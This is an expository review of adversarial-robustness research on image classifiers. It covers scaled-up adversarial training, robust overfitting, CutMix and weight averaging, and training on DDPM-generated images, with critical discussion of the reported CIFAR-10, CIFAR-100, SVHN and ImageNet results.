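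The WRN-28-10 result also shows that, of the 7.5 points gained with web images, 3.1 came from the larger network and 4.35 from the training recipe and the choice and mixing of images. Without web images, going from WRN-34-20 to WRN-70-16 added only 0.3 points. The largest networks may need more data to be worth the extra compute.

The group reused the same settings on other benchmarks without further tuning:

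| Benchmark | Previous best | Combined WRN-70-16 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, no additional images | 69.24% | 74.50% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, with additional images | 72.91% | 80.53% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, no additional images | 18.95% | 30.03% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, with additional images | 28.42% | 36.88% |

These comparisons overstate the recipe's advantage, because the earlier models were much smaller networks with 18 or 50 layers. The comparison on SVHN, a dataset of street numbers, is fairer because both models were WRN-28-10s. The recipe reached 56.83% under AA+MT, compared with 50.08% for standard adversarial training with early stopping.

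### What the limits were

Gowal and colleagues did not find a ceiling for adversarial training, despite their study's title. Robust accuracy was still rising with network size at the largest network they tested. They found that many small improvements add up, but wrote that "fundamentally new techniques might be needed" to go further. Their best model misclassified 34% of test images under attack, including about 25% of the test set that it had classified correctly before the attack.

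Others have since improved on most parts of the recipe. Huang and colleagues reached 63.70% under AutoAttack with 500,000 web images and a redesigned network about half the size of a WRN-28-10. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) reports a loss that beats TRADES by 1.12 points on CIFAR-100 with a WRN-70-16 and the same training procedure. But the basic ingredients are still in use. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) kept TRADES, SiLU, Wide ResNets and weight averaging with τ = 0.995, and reached 74% with far more data and computation. The group's 65.88% in 2020 was therefore limited by the images and computing power it had.

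The individual gains are harder to judge because Gowal and colleagues gave a spread only for the baseline. They also chose the final recipe after seeing how each change scored on the CIFAR-10 test set. Choosing among so many models this way can inflate the result a little, but it can't explain a gain of six or seven points. The improvements on SVHN and CIFAR-100 also suggest that the recipe wasn't fitted to one test set.

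Random variation between runs is a bigger problem for methods that prove robustness. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports that changing the random seed shifts certified robustness by more than many published methods improve it. The ten baseline runs suggest that, for robustness measured by attacks, differences in settings matter more than random variation.

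Findings about training settings are hard to transfer from one study to another. Pang and colleagues found that lowering weight decay from 0.0005 to 0.0001 reduced a WRN-34-10's accuracy under AutoAttack by 5.8 points, more than any single change in the DeepMind study gained. Gowal and colleagues made the same change to their baseline without web images and lost 0.08 points. Neither group explains the difference. Testing one setting at a time can't reveal such interactions. In another example, the cosine schedule did badly on the baseline but was slightly better than the schedule it had lost to when the DeepMind group trained a WRN-70-16 with web images and weight averaging, so the group used it for its best model.

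## Image-mixing augmentation and robust overfitting

The DeepMind group's best model reached about 66% robust accuracy with web images and about 57% without them. In 2021 the group asked how much of that gap it could close by altering and recombining only the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Such data augmentation is routine in image classification, and most CIFAR-10 classifiers already train on copies randomly mirrored and shifted by a few pixels. Three studies from 2020 had found that stronger alterations didn't help adversarial training. The group found that they help considerably if training also averages the network's parameters. Its explanation starts from robust overfitting.

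### Robust overfitting and early stopping

Ordinary image classifiers can usually train until they have memorized the training set without getting worse on new images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that this isn't true of adversarial training. They repeated Mądry's CIFAR-10 experiment and cut the learning rate after 100 and 150 epochs. Robust test accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while robust accuracy on the training images kept rising.

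Robust overfitting occurred on every dataset tested. On ImageNet, with pixel changes of up to 4/255, robust accuracy fell from 37.3% to 14.5% as training continued. TRADES didn't prevent the decline, and its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. Against ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10, the drop was only 2.7 points.

The timing suggests that the cut in the learning rate causes the overfitting, but models trained with smoother schedules also overfit, and their peak performance was lower. Wider networks performed better both at their peak and at the end of training, but their performance still fell between the two.

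Their remedy was early stopping. They held out 1,000 training images to choose the best version of an 18-layer ResNet, which reached 53.1% on the test set. Choosing the version by its test score, which would not be a fair evaluation, gave 53.3%.

Early stopping avoids robust overfitting but gives up the rest of the training run. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, Wu, Xia and Wang (2020) found that a similar network correctly classified about 60% of attacked training images when stopped near epoch 100, compared with more than 80% at epoch 200.

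### MixUp, Cutout and CutMix

Take a photograph of a dog and one of a cat, each 32 by 32 pixels.

- MixUp blends the two photographs. With equal weights, a pixel value of 200 in the dog and 100 in the cat becomes 150, and the label becomes half dog and half cat.
- Cutout hides part of one photograph. A plain 16-by-16 square placed fully inside the dog picture covers a quarter of it, and the label is still "dog".
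- CutMix replaces part of the dog picture with the same part of the cat picture. A 20-by-20 patch covers 400 of the 1,024 pixels, so the label becomes 61% dog and 39% cat.

Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, wrote the last method as

x̃ = M ⊙ x_A + (1 − M) ⊙ x_B,  ỹ = λ · y_A + (1 − λ) · y_B

Here M is a grid with a 1 for each pixel from image A and a 0 for each pixel from image B, ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and λ is the share of ones. In ordinary training on ImageNet, MixUp raised a 50-layer ResNet's accuracy by 1.1 points, Cutout by 0.8 and CutMix by 2.3.

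### Why three studies found no benefit

Rice and colleagues tuned MixUp and Cutout for adversarial training of their 18-layer ResNet. At the end of training, the two methods scored 50.9% and 51.2%, below the 53.1% from early stopping alone. With early stopping, they reached 53.7% and 53.3%, only slightly better than early stopping alone. Of the remedies the team tried, only web images clearly beat early stopping, with a peak of 59.8%.

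Wu and colleagues reached the same conclusion about MixUp and Cutout, but they used Rice's settings. Gowal and colleagues cited Rice's result for these two methods. Some automatic methods, such as RandAugment, did harm in Gowal and colleagues' own tests, but they ran at default settings tuned mainly for ImageNet. Without web images, AutoAugment lowered the score by only 0.43 points.

The three studies therefore gave less independent evidence than they seemed to. The case against MixUp and Cutout depended largely on one team's tuning, and none of the studies tested CutMix or combined augmentation with weight averaging.

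### The averaging hypothesis

In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) built on the idea that weight averaging works like an ensemble of the network's versions from recent training steps. If those versions are getting worse, the average gets worse too. They proposed that averaging helps most when successive versions stay equally accurate but make different mistakes. An augmentation that only stops accuracy from declining could therefore be useful even if it doesn't raise peak accuracy.

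The paper appeared in March 2021, and the NeurIPS conference later accepted it as two papers. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* covers image mixing and adds further tests of the hypothesis. The other covers images from generative models.

Most of the experiments used a WRN-28-10 trained with TRADES for 400 epochs, with one cut in the learning rate two thirds of the way through. The group mixed the images before attacking the result. The reverse order weakened the attack, because cutting and pasting destroys the perturbation.

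The training curves fit the hypothesis well. With only shifted copies of the training images ("crops"), robust accuracy fell soon after the learning-rate cut. Weight averaging raised robust accuracy, but it still declined slowly. With 500,000 web images, robust accuracy did not decline, and averaging still improved it.

MixUp was a cleaner test because, without averaging, its accuracy peaked well below that of crops, though it didn't fall afterward. With averaging, its accuracy climbed until the end of training and overtook that of crops. CutMix also prevented the decline. Without averaging, it peaked at about the same accuracy as crops, and with averaging it reached the highest accuracy of all. Cutout had a similar peak without averaging but still overfitted, and it gained less from averaging than CutMix did.

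Averaging raised the final AA+MT score from 53.66% to 54.44% for the network trained with crops, and from roughly 52.5% to 57.50% for the CutMix network.

The largest of the three gains from averaging doesn't fit this pattern. With no augmentation at all, not even crops, averaging raised robust accuracy from 42.27% to 49.74%, although overfitting was presumably worst in that setting. Averaging must therefore also help in some other way, perhaps by smoothing out a very unstable run.

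### Do successive versions make different mistakes?

To check the second half of the hypothesis, the group saved three snapshots of a network during one CutMix run without averaging. The snapshots had about the same total robust accuracy, but they failed on different images. Of the 10,000 test images, each snapshot failed on an average of 888 that the other two both classified correctly under attack. A majority vote of the three would classify those images correctly.

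The count is suggestive, but it doesn't show how much averaging will help, because an attacker would design a new perturbation against the combined network. The group didn't report the same count for crops, so it isn't clear whether CutMix snapshots disagree more than others.

Averaging the predictions of two separately trained networks gave 55.69% with crops and 56.35% with CutMix. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* reports gains over a single network of 1.25 points for crops and 3.82 points for CutMix, and takes the larger gain as a sign that CutMix produces more varied networks. However, the two gains aren't comparable, because the single network seems to have used weight averaging in the crops comparison but not in the CutMix one. Weight averaging within one CutMix run gave 57.50%, higher than the CutMix pair.

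Averaging parameters is the same as averaging predictions only if the predictions change linearly with the parameters. The group justified this assumption by noting that adversarially trained networks are locally linear. Its earlier work had shown this linearity for small changes to the image, which doesn't guarantee linearity for changes to the parameters.

The last test varied how far back the average reaches. With CutMix, a longer average was always better. With crops, accuracy peaked at a decay rate of 0.9925, which covers roughly the last 130 steps, or a little more than one epoch. Longer averages included too many versions of the model from after the decline had begun. This is probably the strongest support for the hypothesis, because the two curves differ as it predicts.

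### Which augmentations work

Without web images, CutMix improved every network tested, by 1.76 points for an 18-layer ResNet and by 2.9 to 3.6 points for the Wide ResNets. These gains are much larger than the variation between runs. Across ten WRN-28-10 runs, Rebuffi and colleagues measured 54.44% ± 0.39 with crops and 57.50% ± 0.24 with CutMix. The WRN-70-16 rose from 57.17% to 60.07%, then the best result for a model trained without external or generated images. CutMix added 2.4 points on CIFAR-100 but only 0.5 on SVHN, where many pictures show several digits and a pasted patch can make the label ambiguous.

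MixUp gained only about one point over crops. It worked best at α = 0.2, where about two thirds of the blends are at least 90% one image. At α = 1.4, which Rice's team had chosen, only about 12% of the blends are. But Cutout and CutMix worked best with patches 20 pixels wide, which change the picture a lot. The group suggested that robust networks need intact fine detail, such as edges and textures. Blending destroys this detail throughout the image, while cutting and pasting preserves it inside each piece.

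Tests of RandAugment's individual operations support this. Inverting the colors gave accuracy five to seven points lower than the median operation did, and reducing the number of color levels or inverting only the bright pixels also hurt accuracy at some strengths.

The results for automatic augmentation changed between the March preprint and the NeurIPS paper. In the preprint, both AutoAugment and RandAugment lowered robust accuracy, even with averaging. In the NeurIPS paper, they raised it from 54.44% to 55.68% for AutoAugment and 55.46% for a tuned RandAugment. Removing the three harmful operations raised RandAugment's robust accuracy to 56.51%, and adding CutMix raised it to 58.09%. The later figures are more informative because the group had tuned RandAugment for adversarial training, but that tuning doesn't explain why the AutoAugment result reversed.

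Whether CutMix helps also depends on the rest of the training method. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that simply adding CutMix to adversarial training made results considerably worse, while AutoAugment worked well with that paper's own method.

### CutMix with web images

| Network | Crops | CutMix | Web images and crops | Web images and CutMix |
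|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 54.44% | 57.50% | 63.05% | 62.06% |
| WRN-70-16 | 57.17% | 60.07% | 65.88% | 66.56% |

CutMix alone gave about a third of the gain from web images. To explain this, Rebuffi and colleagues found each altered image's nearest neighbor, by visual similarity, among the training images, the test images and the other altered images. For CutMix, 84% of the nearest neighbors were training images and 4% were test images. For MixUp, the figures were 96% and 0.3%. Web images were closest to a training image about as often as to a test image, so they covered parts of the image distribution that recombined training images can't.

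When the group added CutMix to training with half a million extra images, robust accuracy fell by 0.99 points for the smaller WRN-28-10 and rose by 0.68 points for the larger WRN-70-16, to a new record of 66.56%. The group attributed the difference to capacity. It argued that the extra images were already more than the WRN-28-10 could fit, and that CutMix made the task harder and took up capacity the network could have used for real photographs, which are more useful. The WRN-70-16, with seven times as many parameters, had enough capacity for both.

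Web images had also removed robust overfitting, so the small network had the drawbacks of CutMix without needing its main benefit. Results without web images are consistent with the capacity explanation, since CutMix lowered the clean accuracy of the 18-layer and 34-layer ResNets but raised that of every Wide ResNet. But against ℓ2 attacks, CutMix improved the small network by 0.88 points even with web images, perhaps because that task is easy enough to leave some capacity free.

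### What causes robust overfitting?

The DeepMind group found ways around robust overfitting but didn't explain why it happens. An early clue came from Wu and colleagues, who measured how quickly the loss rises when the parameters change slightly. The loss surface was flat until robust accuracy peaked, then grew steeper. Training against harmful changes to the parameters as well as the images raised an 18-layer ResNet's final accuracy from 44.44% to 54.73%. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) found that weight averaging and AutoAugment also lead to flatter solutions. A steepening loss surface is a useful warning sign of robust overfitting, but it doesn't explain why training moves toward steeper solutions.

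There is still no agreement on what causes robust overfitting. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists explanations based on particular training examples, on what networks can represent and on the dynamics of training. Two studies from 2026 attribute much of the effect to a minority of training images.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, ranked CIFAR-10 images by how often the network misclassified them during training. After the learning rate was cut, the network began to fit the 10,000 hardest images just as robust test accuracy began to fall. Its accuracy on the easiest images hardly changed. Removing the 10,000 hardest images raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 53.36%, while removing the 10,000 easiest lowered it to 49.71%. So more data does not always improve robustness, even when it comes from the benchmark itself. But removing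 the hardest images also lowered clean accuracy from 87.19% to 84.70%, so they do contain useful information.

The team concluded that adversarial training can fit the hardest images only by memorizing them. A network trained without the 5,000 hardest classified almost none of them correctly under attack, although a network trained with them could reach 100%. The low accuracy is partly due to selection, since the team chose images that networks tend to get wrong. Stronger evidence is that giving these 5,000 images random labels barely changed robust test accuracy, so their correct labels weren't contributing much.

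In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) connected the problem to model size. For each of several architectures, they trained 60 networks using six methods and counted the training images that all 60 misclassified at their peak. There were 8,979 such images for the small MobileNet-V2, 5,217 for an 18-layer ResNet and 1,559 for a WRN-34-10. A larger network can therefore learn most of the images that a small one cannot.

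They also proved, for a simplified two-layer network, that a small number of unlearnable images can be enough to cause overfitting. The network first learns the feature that identifies the learnable images. Once the loss on those images is small, the remaining updates come mostly from the unlearnable images, whose identifying feature the network can't represent. It fits them by memorizing random noise, which an attacker can exploit on new images. The robust test error goes to zero without unlearnable images but stays near 50% with them, no better than guessing between two classes. The proof assumes that the network can't represent the second feature, so it shows how overfitting can happen, not that it must happen this way in real networks. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, overfitting got steadily worse as they replaced up to 20% of the learnable training images with unlearnable ones.

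Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, studied features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. Their network relied increasingly on these features until its robustness peaked, then dropped many of them in favor of features specific to one class. They argue that ordinary labels cause this, because a label of "100% car" penalizes the network for assigning any probability to "truck" when it sees wheels. Training on another network's predicted probabilities instead preserved the shared features and largely prevented overfitting.

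This might also help explain the DeepMind curves. Models trained with MixUp and CutMix, which mix labels, didn't overfit, while models trained with Cutout, which keeps a single label, did. But MixUp and CutMix pair images at random, so the mixed labels don't reflect which classes look alike, such as cars and trucks. Label smoothing, which also softens the labels without regard to resemblance, had made little difference in the group's 2020 experiments.

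## Training on images from generative models

CutMix gave adversarial training about a third of the benefit of web images, but its pictures stay close to the photographs they come from. A generative model learns from a set of images how to produce new ones, which can differ more from the originals. In 2021 there was little reason to expect this to help much, because Suman Ravuri and Oriol Vinyals had found in 2019 that adding generated images to ordinary ImageNet training improved top-five accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if any of the classifier's five best guesses is right, by only 0.2 points. The DeepMind group tried generated images in adversarial training in its March 2021 preprint on augmentation. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) expanded that work into a full study.

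### The method

The procedure has three steps:

1. Train a generative model and an ordinary, non-robust classifier on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images.
2. Draw new images from the generator, usually 100,000 for each class, and let the classifier assign the pseudo-labels. It was 95.68% accurate on the test images.
3. Train a robust classifier on a mix of the real and generated images.

This is Carmon's procedure with generated images in place of web images from the withdrawn 80M-TI.

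The robust classifier minimizes

α · average over real images of [max over δ in S of L(x + δ, y)] + (1 − α) · average over generated images of [max over δ in S of L(x + δ, ŷ)]

Here ŷ is the pseudo-label, and the mixing factor α is the share of real images in each batch. Setting α = 1 gives Mądry's method, and setting α = 0 trains the classifier only on generated images. The formula uses cross-entropy for L, but the group's CIFAR-10 experiments used TRADES.

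With α = 0.3, a batch of 1,024 images has about 307 real images and 717 generated ones. A 400-epoch run, at 50,000 images per epoch, processes 20 million images. If the generated set has 1 million images, training uses each real image about 120 times and each generated one about 14 times.

### How the same 50,000 images can yield more

The generator and the labeling classifier learn only from the 50,000 training images, so the generated images contain no new evidence about what cats or trucks look like. Gowal and colleagues still expected them to help if they were varied and did not simply duplicate the training set.

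They first tested this with a crude generator. For each class, they used principal component analysis to compress the 5,000 training images to 200 numbers each, then fitted a multivariate normal distribution to those numbers. They drew 100,000 random points from the distribution and turned them back into images, which were colored blurs. Yet when these blurs made up 20% of each batch, the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 rose from 54.44% to 55.37%.

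The exact size of the gain is uncertain, because ten runs without generated images varied by ±0.39 points and 20% blurs was the best of several proportions tested. But every proportion from 10% to 50% helped, so the whole effect is unlikely to be luck. Robust accuracy dropped with more than 50% blurs.

In 2022, Xing, Song and Cheng, in *Why Do Artificially Generated Data Help Adversarial Robustness?*, worked out an explanation for linear models. To predict well without an attacker, a linear model needs only the rule that connects inputs to labels. The best robust model also depends on how the inputs themselves are distributed. In their regression example with normally distributed inputs, its weights are

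θ_ε = (I + λΣ⁻¹)⁻¹ θ₀

where θ₀ is the best model without attacks, Σ is the covariance matrix of the input features (how much they vary, separately and together), I is the identity matrix, and λ is a positive number that depends on the strength of the attack. If the features are uncorrelated, this formula multiplies each weight by s/(s + λ), where s is the variance of that feature. With λ = 1, a feature with variance 4 keeps 80% of its weight, while one with variance 0.25 keeps only 20%. A small change is large compared with the normal range of a feature that hardly varies, so a robust model should rely on it less. To do that, the model has to know the variances, and it can learn those from images without labels.

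This also explains why pseudo-labels help adversarial training more than ordinary training. Xing and colleagues split the final model's error into a part caused by mistakes in the pseudo-labels and a part caused by differences between generated and real inputs. With a perfect generator and unlimited inputs, a linear model trained on the pseudo-labels without attacks reproduces the errors of the model that assigned them, so accuracy doesn't improve. Under attack, the error caused by the pseudo-labels is smaller than the error of a model trained on the real data alone, and the difference grows with the strength of the attack.

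A perfect generator would clearly help, because it would supply new data. To show how a generator fitted to the same training set as the robust model could also help, Xing and colleagues considered inputs in which features far apart in a list are almost unrelated. A generator that correctly assumes this can estimate the covariances from that set more accurately than a direct calculation can, and its samples pass the better estimate on to the robust model.

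Image generators probably help in a similar way. Their design includes assumptions that hold for photographs, such as that nearby pixels are related. The robust classifier shares some of these assumptions, but it isn't trained to model what images look like. This is only an analogy, because the theory covers linear models and most of it assumes that the generator is independent of the training data. Xing later extended the analysis to two-layer networks in *Adversarial Training in High-Dimensional Regression* and found that they predict about as well as a linear model with a particular penalty on large weights.

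The theory also covers poor generators like the Gaussian one. Their images are systematically wrong, which biases the robust model, but a small number of them can still help by reducing random error. Xing and colleagues proved that if each generated image gets the right weight, more of them are always better, even from a poor generator.

Choosing that weight by trial and error takes a lot of computing, because differences between weights showed up only after about 75% of a training run. Xing and colleagues therefore developed a method that adjusts the weight early in training. They tested it on telling airplanes from cars with 1,000 labeled images and 2,000 additional ones, half of which showed neither. Robust accuracy was 76.1% with equal weights, 79.4% with the automatic method and 79.6% with the best fixed weight.

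### Conditions for success

Gowal and colleagues asked when training on generated images would produce a classifier as robust as training on unlimited real ones. For a network of limited capacity, two conditions are enough:

- Condition 1: the labeling classifier is right on every realistic image.
- Condition 2: the generator produces realistic images with the same probabilities as the real world does.

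This is true almost by definition, since the two conditions make the training problem identical to the real one. It also doesn't explain the Gaussian result, because blurs clearly violate the second condition.

For a network of unlimited capacity, they showed that two weaker conditions can replace Condition 2:

- Condition 3: the generator never produces an image that is within the attacker's reach of a realistic image but gets a different label from the classifier.
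- Condition 4: the generator has some chance, however small, of producing images in every region of the space of realistic images.

Suppose 99% of the generated images are blurs and 1% look real. A network with unlimited capacity can learn to resist attacks on all of them. If it makes no errors on the generated images, it also makes none on realistic ones, because the generated images cover them and the labels don't conflict. The blurs therefore do no harm to this network, but in a small network they take up capacity needed for realistic images.

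The third condition is probably close to true for most generators. Attackers who can't see a model's gradient often need thousands of attempts to find an adversarial example, so a generator is unlikely to produce one by accident. The fourth condition is much harder to check, because nobody can list every realistic image. None of these results shows how much harm comes from partly violating a condition, so the group measured it.

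The first experiment used less accurate labeling classifiers. With a classifier that was 74.47% accurate, the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 trained with 1 million images from the best generator fell from 60.73% to 58.15%, and that of a WRN-70-16 fell from 63.58% to 59.83%. Both results were still above 57.14%, the previous record for models trained without external data. In the group's 2019 experiments, robust accuracy had also fallen only slowly as pseudo-labels got worse.

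To test the other conditions, the group needed a "real world" it could sample from at will, so it used an image generator called BigGAN. It trained classifiers on mixtures of BigGAN images and Gaussian blurs, then tested them on 10,000 unseen BigGAN images. As the share of BigGAN images in the training data rose, robust error fell close to zero for networks of every size, and the differences between the networks shrank.

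In the last experiment, blurs made up 99% of the training images, and the other 1% came from zero to ten of the BigGAN classes. Robust accuracy rose as the group added classes, much faster for large networks. With all ten classes, the WRN-70-16 was 17.37 points more accurate than an 18-layer ResNet. This fits the theory that a large network can make up for a poor generator as long as the generator covers the full range of images.

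Classifying the BigGAN images in these experiments was easier than classifying real images. In a separate test, a network trained only on BigGAN images was 94.95% accurate on new BigGAN images but 43.34% accurate on real CIFAR-10 test images. BigGAN images seem to be far less varied than photographs, so the near-zero errors on them don't suggest that a network could reach near-zero error on photographs.

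### Which generator works best

The group compared the Gaussian fit with four neural generators:

- VDVAE is a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress images into codes and rebuild them. It makes new images by decoding random codes.
- BigGAN and StyleGAN2 are generative adversarial networks (GANs). During training, one network produces images while a second tries to tell them from real ones.
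- DDPM, a denoising diffusion probabilistic model, starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image appears.

The usual measure of a generator's quality is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the averages and covariances of features that a network called Inception extracts from real and generated images. Lower values mean a closer match. But a generator that copied its training images would score almost perfectly on FID even though it produced no new images.

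Gowal and colleagues therefore added a nearest-neighbor test. They took 10,000 images each from the training set, the test set and the generator, and used Inception features to find the image most similar to each generated one. Ideally, a third of these neighbors would come from each set. Nearly all would be training images if the generator copied its training data, or other generated images if its output was unrealistic or repetitive.

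| Generator | FID | Neighbor in training set | Neighbor in test set | Neighbor among generated images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 54.44% |
| Gaussian fit | 117.62 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 99.7% | 55.37% |
| VDVAE | 26.44 | 12.0% | 12.1% | 75.9% | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 13.78 | 15.0% | 14.8% | 70.2% | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.57 | 28.1% | 27.2% | 44.7% | 58.17% |
| DDPM | 3.15 | 29.3% | 29.2% | 41.5% | 60.73% |

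The robust accuracies are for a WRN-28-10 trained with 1 million generated images and the best mixing factor for each generator. VDVAE and BigGAN beat the blurs by margins small enough to be chance. DDPM did far better than the others. Rebuffi and colleagues had compared DDPM with VDVAE and BigGAN in the March preprint, and only DDPM images prevented robust overfitting.

Ranking the generative models by FID gives the same order as ranking them by robust accuracy, except that StyleGAN2 has the best FID but gives 2.56 points less robust accuracy than DDPM. StyleGAN2 images raised clean accuracy more, by up to 3.45 points compared with 2.05 for DDPM. FID may therefore be a better guide to which images help ordinary training than to which help adversarial training.

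The nearest-neighbor test ranks all five generators correctly but hardly separates the best two. Gowal and colleagues took the slight excess of training neighbors for StyleGAN2 as a sign of memorization, but a difference of 0.9 points could easily be chance in a sample of 10,000 images. When they repeated the test with features from a different network, 31.2% of DDPM's nearest neighbors were in the training set and 26.4% were in the test set. By the same reasoning, this would suggest that DDPM memorized more than StyleGAN2 had appeared to in the first test. They warned that the numbers are based on an inaccurate measure of similarity.

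A second measure checks whether a generator covers the whole range of real images by counting how many different ones turn up as neighbors. DDPM images matched 49.1% of the test images at least once, compared with 48.3% for StyleGAN2, 39.1% for BigGAN and 33.8% for VDVAE. Real training images matched 52.3%, only slightly more than the two best generators.

The way the group selected images is also a problem for the comparison. For VDVAE and BigGAN, it drew 5 million images and kept those with the highest confidence scores from the labeling classifier, which may have favored typical images over varied ones. The group described the same filtering for DDPM in the preprint but described none in the later paper. The two papers also give different training lengths but report identical clean and robust accuracies for DDPM. It is therefore unclear exactly how the group produced the DDPM result.

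### Telling generated images from real ones under attack

Stronger evidence against FID came from a team led from Princeton that had the same idea at about the same time. Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, started by asking when robustness to attacks on generated images carries over to real ones. They defined a classifier's average robustness, Rob, as the average distance from an image to the nearest input that the classifier gets wrong. For any classifier h, they proved that

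|Rob(h, generated) − Rob(h, real)| ≤ W

where W is the conditional Wasserstein distance. To compute W, match the generated images of each class with real images of the same class so that the average distance between partners is as small as possible. W is that average.

The proof uses the triangle inequality. If an attacker has to move a generated image by at least 0.8 to fool the classifier, and the real image paired with it is 0.1 away, then the attacker has to move the real image by at least 0.7. No tighter bound holds for every classifier, but for photographs the bound probably guarantees very little, since even two similar pictures of a dog usually differ by much more than an attacker is allowed to change.

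W is also hard to estimate from samples, so Sehwag and colleagues looked for a substitute. They first trained an ordinary network to tell real images from generated ones. Even a small four-layer network was almost 100% accurate for every generator, including DDPM, so this test couldn't rank them. They then repeated the test with an attack that altered both kinds of image. If small changes are enough to make the images indistinguishable, the original differences must also have been small.

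Their measure, ARC, adds up how far the network's accuracy stays above 50% as the attacker's limit grows. They proved that W is at least four times ARC, so a high ARC shows that two sets of images are far apart, but a low ARC doesn't prove that they are close. The evidence for ARC as a guide to robustness is therefore mainly experimental.

They trained an 18-layer ResNet on 1 million images from each of seven generators, without any real photographs, and tested it on CIFAR-10 under attack:

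| Generator | FID | ARC | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 3.17 | 0.06 | 53.1% |
| StyleGAN | 2.92 | 0.32 | 45.0% |
| WGAN-ALP | 12.96 | 1.09 | 43.5% |
| E2GAN | 11.26 | 1.19 | 39.6% |
| DiffCrBigGAN | 4.30 | 1.30 | 33.7% |
| NDA | 12.61 | 1.43 | 33.4% |
| DiffBigGAN | 4.61 | 1.55 | 32.4% |

ARC predicted the order of the seven generators exactly, which would be very unlikely by chance. FID predicted it poorly, and not only among the best generators. WGAN-ALP had the worst FID, but training on its images gave robust accuracy 11 points higher than training on DiffBigGAN's. Labels may explain part of this, since the three weakest generators all produce images for a requested class, while three of the best four produce images without a class, which must be labeled separately.

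Training on DDPM images alone also beat training on the real images, which gave 48.7%. The DeepMind group found the same with a WRN-28-10, which scored 58.43% when trained only on DDPM images and 54.44% when trained only on real ones. Training on both raised the score to 60.73%.

When Sehwag and colleagues trained a WRN-34-10 on both real and DDPM images, its accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 53.1% to 60.6%. Using StyleGAN images instead lowered it from 53.1% to 52.5%, although StyleGAN2 images had improved DeepMind's network by 3.73 points. The DeepMind group tuned the mixing factor separately for each generator, which may explain the difference. Sehwag's group gained another 0.5 points on average against ℓ∞ attacks and 0.2 against ℓ2 attacks by choosing images that were harder to tell from real ones.

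They also tested randomized smoothing, whose guarantees don't depend on the choice of attack. With 10 million generated images, it guaranteed correct answers on 66.2% of test images for changes of up to 2/255, compared with 63.8% with Carmon's web images. The benefit of generated images therefore can't come only from gradient masking.

### More images, larger networks

The DeepMind group then increased the number of DDPM images from 1 million to 100 million and trained for 2,000 epochs instead of 400.

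| Network | CIFAR-10 only | 1 million DDPM images | 1 million, with CutMix | 100 million, longer training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer ResNet | 50.64% | not reported | not reported | 58.50% |
| WRN-28-10 | 54.44% | 60.73% | 60.73% | 63.38% |
| WRN-70-16 | 57.14% | 63.58% | 64.20% | 66.10% |

With 100 million generated images, even the 18-layer ResNet beat a WRN-70-16 that has about 24 times as many parameters but was trained on CIFAR-10 alone. The larger networks gained roughly another 2.5 points with the increase to 100 million. Because the group changed the number of images and the length of training together, it isn't clear how much each contributed. A run of 2,000 epochs processes 100 million images, so training didn't have to repeat any generated image.

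CutMix improved the WRN-70-16 but not the WRN-28-10, the same pattern as with web images. With CutMix, increasing the depth to 106 layers raised the score only from 64.20% to 64.58%.

Gowal and colleagues wrote that their best model beat every RobustBench entry trained with external data, though in their abstract they claimed only to beat most earlier work that used such data. The best such entry in their comparison was the group's own 2020 model, at 65.87%. The new model's lead of 0.23 points is smaller than the variation between identical training runs. The group also left out a WRN-70-16 trained with web images and CutMix, for which it had reported 66.56% in its March preprint, possibly because it excluded preprints less than two months old. That model was 0.46 points ahead of the new one, so it is fairer to say that generated images roughly matched web images.

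It took far more generated images to match the results from web images. With plain crops, the WRN-70-16 scored 65.88% with 500,000 web images and 63.58% with one million DDPM images. On other benchmarks, generated images did not match web images. Against ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10, the group's best scores were 82.32% with web images and CutMix, according to RobustBench, and 80.38% with DDPM images and CutMix. On CIFAR-100, the scores were 36.88% with web images and 34.64% with DDPM images and CutMix.

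### Smaller gains on ImageNet

The method helped on every other benchmark that the group tried, but not equally:

| Benchmark | Network | Without DDPM images | With DDPM images | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | WRN-70-16 | 74.50% | 78.31% | 3.81 |
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-70-16 | 30.03% | 33.49% | 3.46 |
| SVHN | WRN-28-10 | 56.83% | 60.90% | 4.07 |
| TinyImageNet | WRN-28-10 | 21.56% | 26.66% | 5.10 |
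| ImageNet, 4/255 | 152-layer ResNet | 44.44% | 45.30% | 0.86 |

On CIFAR-100, CutMix alone raised the WRN-70-16 to 32.43%, so DDPM images were only about one percentage point better than recombining the training images. The labeling classifier was also less accurate on that dataset, at 79.98%. On SVHN, CutMix reached only 57.32%, and nearly all of the improvement came from generated images.

The largest gain, on TinyImageNet, is the least convincing because it includes a benefit from external data, unlike the gains on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. The group trained the robust classifier on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes and smaller images, but its generator was trained on the full ImageNet, which has many more photographs of those classes.

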